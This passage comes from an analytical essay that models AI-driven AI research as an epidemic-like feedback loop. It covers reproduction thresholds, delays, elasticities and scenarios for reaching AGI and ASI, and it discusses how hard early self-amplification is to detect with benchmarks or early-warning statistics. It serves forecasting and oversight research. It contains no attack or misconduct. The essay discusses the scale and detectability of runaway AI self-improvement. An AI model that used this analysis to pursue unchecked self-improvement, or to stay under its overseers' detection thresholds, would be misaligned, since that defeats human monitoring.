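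dξ/dt = −vσ × ξ(t) + vχa × ξ(t − τ).

If the lead grows exponentially at a rate r, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−rτ) at the earlier time. Substituting this gives

r + vσ = vσ × R_AI × e^(−rτ).

At r = 0, the exponential equals one and the equation reduces to R_AI = 1. The delay drops out, so it affects how fast the lead grows but not where the threshold is. When r is small, e^(−rτ) is close to 1 − rτ, and solving for r gives Burtsev's formula:

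r = vσ(R_AI − 1)/(1 + vσR_AIτ).

Below the threshold, r is negative and the lead fades. Capability does not fall, though. The history without the extra improvement simply catches up.

Suppose vσ is 1 a year, so that a year of progress at the current pace would by itself cut research productivity by about 63%. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) provide some support for a value of this size in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They average estimates from three subfields of AI research and get 1.01 for the rate at which ideas become harder to find, which corresponds to σ if capability is measured by algorithmic efficiency. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, v is ln 3, or about 1.1, so vσ is also about 1.1. Chan and colleagues assume that it doubles every 4.5 months, which would make vσ about 1.9.

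The table shows how long a lead takes to double with a delay of six months, using the full equation.

| R_AI | vσ = 1 a year | vσ = 2 a year | Limit as vσ increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 21 years | 14 years | 7.1 years |
| 1.1 | 10.7 years | 7.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 1.5 | 2.35 years | 1.6 years | 10 months |
| 2 | 1.3 years | 11 months | 6 months |

The last column matches the doubling times for an epidemic with six-month rounds because the growth rate approaches ln R_AI/τ, the fixed-interval formula. With no delay, the growth rate is vσ(R_AI − 1), the textbook formula with a generation time of 1/(vσ).

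Between these extremes, Burtsev's equation matches an epidemic in which people become infectious after a fixed delay τ and then stay infectious for an average of 1/(vσ). The mean generation time is therefore τ + 1/(vσ). In the first column, the delay is six months and the mean generation time is a year and a half. Doubling the pace of research shortens the generation time to one year, but no increase in pace can bring it below the six-month delay.

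These doubling times also assume that v, σ and R_AI stay constant. Few people would expect that over 10 or 20 years, so the longer times mainly show how slowly the lead grows at first.

### Why the threshold has no visible mark

If vσ were 1 per year, the lead would be only about 7% larger a year after R_AI reached 1.1. Progress from other sources could easily hide a change of that size, so a newly supercritical loop can look like ordinary acceleration.

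The reverse mistake is just as easy. In Burtsev's model, the pace of progress is the product of baseline research productivity, the ease of finding new ideas and the feedback from AI. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so if we ignore the delay,

growth rate of the pace = growth rate of baseline productivity + vσ(R_AI − 1).

Suppose one laboratory has an R_AI of 0.5 and outside investment that raises its baseline productivity at a rate of 60% a year, while another has an R_AI of 1.1 and fixed inputs. If vσ is 1 a year, the first laboratory's pace grows at 60% − 50% = 10% a year and the second's at 0% + 10% = 10%, so their progress looks the same for now. If investment in the first laboratory stopped growing, its pace would start falling at a rate of 50% a year, while the second would continue to accelerate.

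Burtsev therefore calls rapid growth in capability "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" that a loop is supercritical. Doubling researchers or computing power can double v, but in the simplest version of his model it doubles both the hardening and the feedback, so R_AI stays the same. More computing power could still raise R_AI indirectly, for example if it let researchers test more of the AI's ideas and so increased χ.

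### The excess over baseline

The same equation shows how much feedback could add before the threshold. If baseline productivity grows steadily and R_AI stays fixed below one, progress settles at a constant pace of 1/(1 − R_AI) times the pace without feedback. The same formula gives the average size of a chain of infection. At R_AI = 0.5, half of all progress would come from feedback, and at 0.8, four-fifths would.

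In practice, R_AI may rise too quickly for progress to settle. Suppose outside inputs grow just fast enough that the pace would stay constant without feedback, and vσ starts at 1 a year. If R_AI then rises evenly from 0 to 1 over two years, the pace when it reaches one is 2.3 times the baseline. If the rise takes five years, the pace is 5 times the baseline. Both figures ignore the delay, which would lower them. In these examples, the excess over the baseline is small when feedback first appears but no longer small by the time R_AI reaches one.

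With fixed inputs, by contrast, the pace of research falls until R_AI reaches one. If R_AI takes five years to rise to one, the pace would by then be 29% of its starting level. An observer who looked only at the pace would see research at its slowest just as the loop became self-amplifying.

The quiet crossing in the epidemic examples is therefore only one possibility for AI. Outside inputs have been growing quickly, so a gradual rise in R_AI could produce visible acceleration well before the threshold. The crossing would still be hard to see, because the acceleration would continue smoothly through it. The approach would look uneventful only if R_AI stayed low until shortly before the crossing, or if growth in outside inputs slowed as R_AI rose.

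### The condition in terms of elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues reach the same threshold using elasticities, a standard tool in economics. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If 1% more fertiliser raises a harvest by 0.3%, the elasticity of the harvest to fertiliser is 0.3.

In their basic model, a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency affects the rate of discovery in two ways. It directly makes the next improvement easier or harder to find. It also makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help find improvements. The strength of this second effect is the product of the elasticities of its two steps, because each step multiplies the effect of the one before.

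Suppose the direct elasticity is 0.2, a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency makes AI systems 3% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.3%. The elasticity through capability is then 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and the total elasticity is 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1.

The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is the rate of discovery divided by the current level of efficiency. When that level rises by 1%, discovery has to rise by more than 1% for growth to speed up. Acceleration is therefore self-sustaining only if the total elasticity exceeds one. At exactly one, growth is exponential, and below one it gradually slows unless outside inputs increase. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the direct elasticity is well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so without help from AI, steady progress requires more and more research effort.

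To compare this with Burtsev's condition, take his capability measure to be the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, and ignore the delay. In the example, the direct elasticity of 0.2 falls short of one by 0.8, and this shortfall is σ. The route through capability is χa, or 0.9. Then

R_AI = 0.9/(1 − 0.2) = 1.125.

The total elasticity, which is 0.2 plus the strength of the capability route, exceeds one when that strength exceeds 0.8. R_AI exceeds one under the same condition, and adding the delay would not change this. Away from the threshold the two numbers differ (1.1 and 1.125 here), so a total elasticity from one paper should not be read as an R_AI from the other.

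### Full automation as a special case

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, apply the same test to fully automated AI research. They assume that the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software quality. Progress then accelerates if the returns to adding researchers exceed the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Their average estimates are 1.40 for the returns and 1.01 for the rate, a ratio of about 1.4. With these values, each doubling of software quality raises its growth rate by about 31%.

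Under the same estimates, a loop that passed on less than about 72% of the gain from full automation would be subcritical. Chan and colleagues judge that AI research has not yet reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues, who also place the loop below the threshold in a rough calibration.

The ratio of 1.4 is weak evidence about what full automation would do. The central estimates for the three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9, and two of the three 90% intervals extend well below one. The estimates use the number of people publishing papers as a proxy for research effort. They also come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have depended on more computers.

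The estimate of 1.40 for the returns to adding researchers is surprising because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, economists usually assume that these returns are at most one because researchers duplicate each other's work. If the returns were exactly one and ideas still got harder at a rate of 1.01, the ratio would be 0.99, just below the threshold. Fitting the model with returns capped at one would probably change the 1.01 too, but the conclusion still depends heavily on an uncertain estimate.

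### Improvements are not countable

In an epidemic, R is the average number of people each infected person infects, and those infections can in principle be counted. Research improvements are harder to count because they have no natural unit. A new training method might count as one improvement or as a hundred small ones. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also notes that some AI feedback loops have no clear generations. R_AI avoids the need to count successors by comparing percentage effects.

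This solution makes the threshold depend on how researchers measure capability. Suppose outside inputs stay fixed and an index of AI capability rises from 10 to 11, then to 12.1 and 13.3, over three years. The index grows by 10% every year, so measured by the index, the loop is exactly at the threshold. But if the index is the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, efficiency grew 2.7-fold in the first year, 3.0-fold in the second and 3.4-fold in the third. Measured by efficiency, growth is accelerating and the loop is supercritical.

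Chess has the same ambiguity. Programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating system for players, but Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. A claim that AI research has or has not passed its threshold is meaningful only for a stated measure. Burtsev's measure has the advantage of being tied to what research tasks cost, but the answer can still depend on which tasks researchers include.

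### Chance matters less

Just above the threshold, most chains of infection that start with one person die out by chance. An AI feedback loop is much less likely to die out this way, because many people and AI systems work on improvements at once and one failed idea has little effect on the total. Baseline growth also keeps supplying new improvements, as travellers keep bringing a virus into a country. Even if feedback failed completely for six months, it could start again from the next model.

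Chance still plays some role because AI development depends on a few large steps. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more, so a failed training run could delay a whole round of the loop. A lucky discovery could make the loop reach the threshold sooner. Such events would make progress uneven and R_AI harder to estimate, but would probably not stop a supercritical loop permanently.

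Once R_AI is above one, growth does not depend on a rare chain of improvements surviving, so AI research lacks one source of delay found in epidemics. The early period can still seem quiet, but only because growth is slow and feedback is hard to separate from everything else that drives progress.

### The strength of feedback changes with progress

Improvements in AI research can change R_AI, whereas new infections barely change R early in an epidemic. In Burtsev's model, growing capability raises both χ and σ, so R_AI can first rise and later fall. As capability approaches the limit of what a research paradigm can deliver, σ grows without bound and R_AI falls towards zero, ending the period above the threshold. Chan and colleagues also expect the returns to research to drop below the threshold eventually, because computation has physical limits.

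Bottlenecks could end acceleration much sooner. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system whose computing cost comes from two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. Suppose each accounts for half the cost. If AI makes the improvable process ten times as efficient, the total cost falls by 45%. That process then makes up only 9% of the remaining cost, so improving it by another 1% lowers the total by just 0.09%. The feedback loop weakens even if AI remains just as good at improving that process.

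Some processes also have little room to improve. If software already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, no improvement can more than double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting temporary accelerations "growth spurts" and think they are likely, because AI will be better at some parts of model development than others. A spurt that began just above the threshold could end before anyone noticed it.

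### What counts as part of the loop

A person infected with a virus can usually pass on the same virus, but only some AI capabilities help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising algorithms, from the broad capabilities that produce most economic value. Their condition for accelerating algorithmic efficiency includes only the narrow ones. AI could rapidly get better at improving algorithms while its usefulness in most jobs grew at an ordinary pace, for example because those jobs required hard-to-collect data.

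The line between baseline growth and feedback is also unclear. Spending on new computers counts as an outside input if investors would have funded it anyway, but as part of a feedback loop if revenue from better AI systems pays for it. Suppose the software loop has an R_AI of 0.7, and the loops through revenue and new computers add 0.4 on the same scale. Research is then subcritical if computing power stays fixed, but the whole system, including the company's finances, is supercritical at 1.1.

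Cunningham and colleagues expect the wider economic loops to be slower than the software loop, and note that AI companies still fund much of their spending with outside investment. Anyone estimating the excess over baseline therefore needs to specify what the baseline includes. Counting all spending on computers as baseline leaves out any feedback that works through revenue.

### Several laboratories together

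So far, R_AI has described a single loop, but AI laboratories also learn from one another. They read each other's papers, use the same software, hire each other's staff and sometimes have access to the same models. Burtsev shows that such exchanges can make a group of laboratories supercritical even if each would be subcritical alone.

Suppose two laboratories each have an R_AI of 0.7 from their own work, and each unit of improvement at one also produces 0.4 units at the other. If both start with one unit, each has 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units after a round, so improvements grow at both.

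For larger groups, Burtsev puts these numbers into a matrix, with one row for each laboratory receiving improvements and one column for each laboratory producing them. He divides each row by the receiving laboratory's σ. The group's reproduction number is the matrix's spectral radius, which here is the factor by which improvements eventually multiply per round. For two laboratories with the same internal number, the reproduction number equals that internal number plus the square root of the product of the two transfers.

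| Transfer from A to B | Transfer from B to A | Reproduction number of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.7 |

In the last row, each improvement at A gives B a large but temporary boost, and A gets nothing back. Transfers raise the pair's reproduction number only if they run in both directions. The third row has a larger total transfer than the second (1.0 compared with 0.8) but a lower reproduction number, because the exchange is less balanced.

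The analogy with epidemics holds well here. A virus with an R of 0.7 within each of two towns can spread indefinitely if people infect enough others in the neighbouring town, and epidemiologists use the same kind of matrix to calculate this. Burtsev proves his network result for a system without delays, and he assumes the transfers in his numerical examples. Real transfers between AI companies are largely unknown and could shrink if companies published less or restricted access to their models. In the second row of the table, a company that measured only its own loop would find an R_AI of 0.7, although the two companies together were already above the threshold.

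## How long the early period could last in AI

Whether a loop runs within one company or across several, it becomes noticeable only once progress is clearly ahead of its old trend. A simple equation gives a rough idea of how long that takes:

dA/dt = kA^E.

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the total elasticity, which has to exceed one for self-sustaining acceleration. The constant k stands for everything that stays fixed, such as computing power and the number of human researchers. If A starts at 1 and k is ln 3, or about 1.1 a year, efficiency at first grows threefold a year. At E = 1 it would keep that pace indefinitely, which is the old trend. Above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and the solution is

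A(t) = (1 − (E − 1)kt)^(−1/(E − 1)).

At E = 1.1, efficiency is about 7% above the old trend after one year, 33% above it after two and double it after three. At E = 1.5, efficiency is 10% above the old trend after six months and 64% above it after a year. These figures are illustrative and assume that all other inputs stay fixed, whereas AI companies are increasing those inputs quickly.

The lead starts small because efficiency has to rise before research speeds up, and the gains from faster research then take time to accumulate. In the first months the lead is roughly (E − 1)k²t²/2, so it quadruples when the time doubles. A stronger loop therefore shortens the wait less than proportionally. E = 1.5 is five times as far above the threshold as E = 1.1, but it only cuts the time efficiency takes to get 10% ahead from 14 months to six.

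All these waits would be 40% shorter at the starting pace that Chan and colleagues assume, about 6.3-fold growth a year. After one year, the two assumed starting paces give results that differ by a factor of two, far more than the 7% lead at E = 1.1.

### Gains that arrive in generations

In this equation, every gain in efficiency speeds up research immediately, but real gains take time to have that effect. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that this delay varies enormously. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Improving pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, takes months. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

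Suppose gains feed back only every six months, when a new model replaces the old one. Between releases, efficiency grows at a constant rate that depends on its level at the last release. The table compares this case with immediate feedback and gives efficiency as a multiple of the old trend.

| Time | E = 1.1, immediate | E = 1.1, six-month generations | E = 1.5, immediate | E = 1.5, six-month generations |
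|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 1 year | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.64 | 1.19 |
| 18 months | 1.17 | 1.10 | 6.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 years | 1.33 | 1.22 | infinite | 6.4 |

Modeling feedback in generations, rather than as immediate, lengthens the early period by only a few months. At E = 1.5, efficiency takes 16 months instead of 12 to get 64% ahead. At E = 1.1, it takes 27 months instead of 24 to get 33% ahead. The two versions differ most later on. At E = 1.5, the equation with immediate feedback reaches infinity after 22 months, but the version with generations never does.

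### A floor under the generation time

Ord shows that this difference is general. If each generation takes six months, only a finite number can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total by that date is finite, however fast the gains grow. The same holds if generations get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, because such a loop cannot outpace one that runs at the minimum from the start.

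Growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit before that date. In an example Ord takes from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, AI systems do the research that doubles computing speed, so each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, for a total of four years. If the nth generation instead took 1/n years, the total time would grow without limit, and growth could not reach infinity in finite time, even with enormous gains in each generation.

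Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. The fastest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they should soon run out of improvements unless the slower parts improve too. He thinks an intelligence explosion might begin with exponential growth at a human pace, then speed up as generations got shorter. Once generations could not get any shorter, growth would be exponential again, but much faster, until capability approached a ceiling.

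A minimum generation length has little effect on the early period. Suppose each generation raises efficiency by 73%, which matches the old trend of threefold growth a year if generations take six months. If the first generation takes six months and each later one is 10% shorter, efficiency is 6% ahead of the trend after almost a year and double the trend after 28 months. With a minimum of one month, generations stop shortening only after four years, when efficiency is already growing more than 700-fold a year.

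Ord's result therefore casts doubt on progress becoming infinitely fast, but gives no reason to expect a long quiet period. The length of that period depends on how long generations take now and how soon they start to shorten. Ord warns that growth without a singularity can still be dangerously fast, for example if a decade of progress at the human pace took one year.

### The time to infinity and the time to notice

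A similar caution applies to a result about the whole economy. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a column about the model, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they write that output may take "many decades" to diverge to infinity if feedback is only just strong enough.

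That statement is about reaching infinity, and large effects on output could come much sooner. In the equation for algorithmic efficiency, the time to infinity is 1/((E − 1)k), which is 9 years at E = 1.1 and 91 years at E = 1.01. But even at E = 1.01, efficiency after about 10 years is twice what the old trend would have produced. Whole economies take longer because they start from much slower growth. At E = 1.1, a quantity that initially grew by 3% a year would need more than 300 years to reach infinity.

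The economic model also suggests that growth might rise noticeably before the threshold. If AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, growth becomes explosive when that share reaches 13%, but automating 8% would already double the economy's long-run growth. An economy that settled into that faster growth would look very different before it passed the threshold.

These percentages depend on the strong assumption that slow progress on tasks only humans can do never holds back total output. Davidson and colleagues make this assumption in how they combine tasks, but they consider such bottlenecks important in reality. With bottlenecks, the growth from a fixed amount of automation eventually trails off, although automating new tasks fast enough could compensate.

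In this kind of model, the timescale can fall from decades to a few years as the feedback strengthens further above the threshold. In one simple simulation without bottlenecks, AI fully automates software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors, and output reaches infinity within six years.

### Burtsev's scenarios

Burtsev simulates the whole path of AI capability, including the years after R_AI falls back below one. He sets current capability at 0 and the limit of the present research paradigm at 1. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could mean broad competence across a specified set of tasks, at 0.5, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), with substantially better performance on the same tasks, at 0.8.

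Without feedback, the path reaches the AGI marker after 24 years, in 2050. Burtsev chose this date to fit expert surveys. The feedback delay is six months. At first, half of each potential gain reaches successor systems, and this share rises towards one. The scenarios differ only in the recursive gain, a.

| Scenario | Recursive gain | R_AI at the start | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
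| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 0.75 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev stresses that these are "not probabilistic forecasts". Nobody has directly measured the recursive gain, how fast research gets harder or how quickly the transmitted share rises, so he chose values that produce different kinds of behaviour.

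For the weak scenario, solving his equations with these values shows R_AI rising above one at about 2.7 years, peaking at only 1.06, and falling back below one at about 7.6 years, well before AGI. During those five years, the pace of progress increases by less than 1% and a small lead in capability would grow by about 2%, so an observer would see nothing unusual.

Yet feedback brings AGI forward by 11 years in this scenario. It keeps the pace of progress at or above 86% of its starting value, whereas without feedback the pace would fall to a quarter of that value by the AGI marker, because research keeps getting harder. Most of the benefit comes from feedback nearly cancelling this growing difficulty for 13 years, both above and below the threshold. The temporary period of amplification, to which Burtsev attributes the lasting lead, contributes little by itself. In such a case, the main sign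 of a powerful loop would be steady progress, so an observer waiting for acceleration would miss it.

Even in the strong scenario, feedback adds little at first. R_AI starts at 3.75, but after one year capability has covered 4.2% of the distance to the limit, compared with 4.0% without feedback. After two years, the figures are 9.3% and 7.7%. With feedback, capability then reaches 17% after three years, 32% after four and 50%, the AGI marker, after four and a half. It reaches ASI only 0.45 years later.

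That slow start depends heavily on the date Burtsev chose for AGI without feedback. His values imply that a year of progress at the starting pace makes research only about 8% less productive. The estimates from AI research in the previous section imply a rate at least 12 times higher. At that rate, everything in the model except the six-month delay would happen much faster, so the scenarios are more useful for comparing the shape of growth than for estimating how many years the slow start might last.

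### Reasons to expect a short period

The calculations at E = 1.1 assume that feedback stays just above the threshold, but it may not stay there for long, because a new model could strengthen it in one step. Chan and colleagues estimate how many researchers one company could run if AI reached expert level at today's running costs. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. In one set of AI research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens per run of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ.

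Those millions would still share the same computers for experiments, so research would not speed up in proportion. But Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years if returns to research stayed at the average of past estimates and no other bottleneck appeared. Their values correspond to an E of 1.39. With this E and their faster starting pace, the equation with immediate feedback puts efficiency 25% above its old trend after only six months.

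Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also start from AI that can fully automate AI research. In their model, the explosion's course depends on how much automation initially speeds up research, the returns to further research, and how far efficiency is from its limits. They estimate a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of recent progress into one year.

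The required value of E depends heavily on the initial speed-up. At threefold growth a year, three years of progress is a 27-fold gain. Achieving that gain in one year would require an E of about 1.86 without an initial speed-up, but only 1.27 if automation doubled the pace of research on the first day. With the doubling, there might be hardly any quiet period after full automation, because progress would already be twice as fast at the start. The estimate is less informative about a loop that passes the threshold while people still do much of the research.

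Generations might also get shorter. Ord discusses 2025 work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson on AI systems that speed up the training of their successors, which would let the next round of improvements start sooner. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could also improve the same model repeatedly after its initial training, without waiting for a new training run. They acknowledge that nobody knows how far either approach can go.

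Finally, feedback may strengthen as AI becomes more capable. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. They calculate that acceleration would become self-sustaining if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since the launch of coding agents, which would mean an R_AI of about 0.6. They also see ample evidence that this effect has been growing.

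A loop that is strengthening quickly when it reaches the threshold spends little time just above it. With a vσ of 1 a year and no delay, a small lead in capability would double in a little under two years if R_AI passed one while rising by 0.4 a year, but would take seven years if R_AI stopped rising at 1.1.

### Reasons to expect a long period, or none

Computing power may be the most serious obstacle to a fast loop. Researchers need it to test ideas, and larger AI systems may need larger experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments needed proportionally more computing power as training runs grew. Better algorithms alone would not remove this limit, because although each experiment would need less computing power, the training runs that experiments have to imitate would also become effectively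 larger.

Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in this way. Small experiments sometimes mislead researchers about what will work in a large model, but researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small models. Better prediction methods would weaken the bottleneck, and AI systems might help develop them.

A shortage of computing power affects the early period most if it limits experiments. If it only limits how capable a system companies can run, its effects may come later. Burtsev adds this second kind of limit to his weak scenario, assuming that ASI needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI and that the available power grows by about a quarter each year. If companies reach AGI with eight times the computing power it needs, the limit never matters. If they have only twice what it needs, the limit delays ASI but doesn't change the early years. It delays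 AGI itself only if computing power runs short before then.

Training time could keep generations long even if AI made all other research instantaneous. If a six-month generation includes three months of training, removing the other work would only halve its length. That speedup would also come mostly at once, so progress might jump and then settle down instead of continuing to accelerate.

Some of the feedback loops that are more likely to sustain accelerating AI progress may also be slower. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three loops could sustain it by itself at about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology, and 80% for producing more chips. But hardware typically depends on manufacturing and construction that take years, as Chan and colleagues note. If the software loop were too weak and hardware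 had to provide the feedback, acceleration could still sustain itself, but the early period could last much longer.

The software loop could also be weaker than past data suggest, because those data come from years when computing power grew rapidly, and some algorithms are much more useful at large scale. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, brings much larger gains with a lot of computing power than with a little. Chan and colleagues say that returns would be lower if computing power stopped growing or grew slowly. They also give reasons the true returns might be higher. For example, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training.

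Data could be another constraint. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. This constrains AI research less than many other fields, because AI systems can test a change to a program and learn from the result. In biology, they would often have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. Progress would therefore look negligible for longer to people who watched only fields like biology.

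The loop might also exceed the threshold only briefly, in one of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect. Suppose E stays at 1.1 until efficiency has grown tenfold and then drops to 1. The spurt would last 22 months and leave efficiency 28% above its old trend. Growth would then continue at about fourfold a year instead of threefold, a lasting change that might still look like the result of higher spending. If E dropped well below 1 instead, growth would slow and efficiency could eventually fall below its old trend. The early period would then end without any obvious acceleration.

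## Which measurements could reveal the loop in time

A simple test for a feedback loop is whether AI is improving faster than its past trend. Suppose the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by 15 points a year, and every tripling of algorithmic efficiency adds 15 points. The table shows how far the loop with E = 1.1 would raise the index above that trend.

| Years since the loop began | Points gained on the old trend | Points gained with the loop | Lead in points | Lead in time |
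|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15.9 | 0.9 | 3 weeks |
| 2 | 30 | 33.9 | 3.9 | 3 months |
| 3 | 45 | 54.6 | 9.6 | 8 months |

The lead after one year is smaller than the one-point gain that Cunningham and colleagues note between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. New results can also change the scores of older models, because Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the index, estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together. A revision of half a point would be more than half of the first year's lead.

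The example also overstates the lead, because it credits the whole rise in the index to better algorithms. From data on past models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index gains about 6.5 points whenever effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows by a factor of 2.7. Tripling efficiency every year would add about 7 points a year, and the recent growth in training compute would add about 10. On these figures, the loop's lead is 0.4 points after one year, 1.8 after two and 4.6 after three.

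Suppose scores vary so much that an observer would trust only a lead of at least four points. She would wait about two years if the lead grew as in the table, and nearly three if it grew at the slower rate. By then, efficiency would be growing four- or fivefold a year instead of threefold.

Measuring algorithmic efficiency directly would not help much at present, because published estimates of its growth differ by much more than the loop's early effect. In its first year, the loop raises annual growth in efficiency from threefold to 3.2-fold. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of threefold growth a year for pretraining, and of 3.5-fold and tenfold for all stages of training together. Another study they list finds that pretraining algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest.

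METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that AI systems can complete, have reached a different limit, which is the range that METR's current tasks can measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company is handing a growing share of AI development to its own models. It cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. If horizons double every four months, a lead of three weeks makes them about 13% longer than expected, and METR's current tasks will not detect that difference between models whose horizons they cannot measure.

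Even a clear acceleration would not show its cause. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency count equally in effective compute, so a company could match the loop's first-year lead by training with 7% more compute than the trend predicts. At recent rates, training compute grows that much in about two weeks. More money for researchers or data could have the same effect. Burtsev concludes that diagnosing a loop requires estimates of the recursive gain and of rising difficulty over several development cycles, rather than the slope of a benchmark.

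### Estimating reproduction directly

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when travellers keep bringing in new cases, and they solve it by estimating R from who infected whom. They usually know only the dates of infection, so they use the typical generation time to estimate how many new infections each earlier one caused.

Suppose a town had 80 new infections two weeks ago, 100 last week and 120 this week. If half of all transmissions take one week and half take two, this week's infections come from the equivalent of 90 earlier ones (half of 80 plus half of 100), so R is 120/90, or about 1.3. If 30 of this week's 120 patients caught the virus abroad, only 90 infections are local and R is 1, even though the total is the same.

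Baseline growth in AI research corresponds to the infected travellers in an epidemic, and it accounts for much of the total. A laboratory can't trace an algorithm's origins through interviews, as health workers can with patients, but it could measure each step by which one improvement leads to the next.

| Quantity | Nearest counterpart in an epidemic | How a laboratory could measure it |
|---|---|---|
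| Research productivity gained per unit of capability | Number of people a patient could infect | Give similar teams an older or a newer model and compare their results |
| Share of the gain that reaches successor systems | Share of contacts who become infected | Record which AI-made improvements pass evaluation and enter the next model |
| Cycle length | Generation time | Record when an improvement is made and when later research first uses it |
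| Rising difficulty | Fewer people left to infect | Hold the AI tools fixed and track what each further improvement costs |

Burtsev adds transfers between organisations to this list. He writes that the most informative signal is whether each gain in research capability is becoming more effective at producing the next one. A laboratory could notice such a change while the pace of progress still looked normal, because it could compare one step of the loop with the next without waiting for the steps to accumulate.

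The comparison of teams is the hardest measurement to replace with ordinary records. If a laboratory compares people who use AI heavily with people who use it little, any difference it finds may come from the people rather than the AI. Assigning models to teams at random would solve that problem, but some teams would have to work without the best model for a whole project, and a company racing its competitors may refuse to allow that.

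### Slow recovery as an early warning

Some early-warning methods require no knowledge of the mechanism. Below a threshold, a system recovers from small disturbances, but more slowly as it nears the threshold. In Burtsev's model, with a vσ of 1 a year and a six-month delay, half of a small lead in capability disappears within eight months without feedback. The same loss takes 1.8 years at an R_AI of 0.5, about 5 years at 0.8 and 10 years at 0.9.

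Near a critical threshold, disturbances take longer to fade, which scientists call critical slowing down. They look for two signs of it in repeated measurements. Successive readings become more alike because each disturbance lasts longer, and the fluctuations get larger because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded.

Unlike a trend line, these signs could appear before R_AI reaches one, but detecting them would require a long record. In the same example, the correlation between one year's reading and the next would be about 0.68 at an R_AI of 0.5 and 0.93 at 0.9. With ten yearly readings, the random error in the correlation is about 0.23, nearly as large as the difference. Reliably telling an R_AI of 0.5 from one of 0.9 would take more than 30 years of data. Weekly readings would hardly shorten that, because readings taken close together mostly reflect the same disturbances.

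A virus with five-day rounds is more suitable because it goes through about 70 rounds a year. Even so, the study of falling vaccination that dated the threshold to within a few months used 100 simulated records of the same decline. AI research has one record, and it covers only a few development cycles since AI began to do much of the work.

False alarms are also likely. Successive readings become more alike if an index averages over a longer period, or if disturbances last longer, as when a company signs a three-year contract for chips. Fluctuations grow if testing becomes less consistent. An observer who ran a new test every quarter, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in five years if the tests were independent.

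Even a correct alarm would not show that R_AI will cross the threshold, since R_AI might rise to 0.9 and stay there. The method would also miss a loop that jumped over the threshold when a new model arrived, because there would be no slow approach to detect.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues derive their threshold of 15% per index point from three quantities, whose product has to exceed one.

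1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both have been growing about threefold a year, which makes the return 1.
2. The effect of capability on research is the increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is the unknown quantity.
3. The effect of efficiency on capability is the 6.5 index points that come from multiplying efficiency by 2.7.

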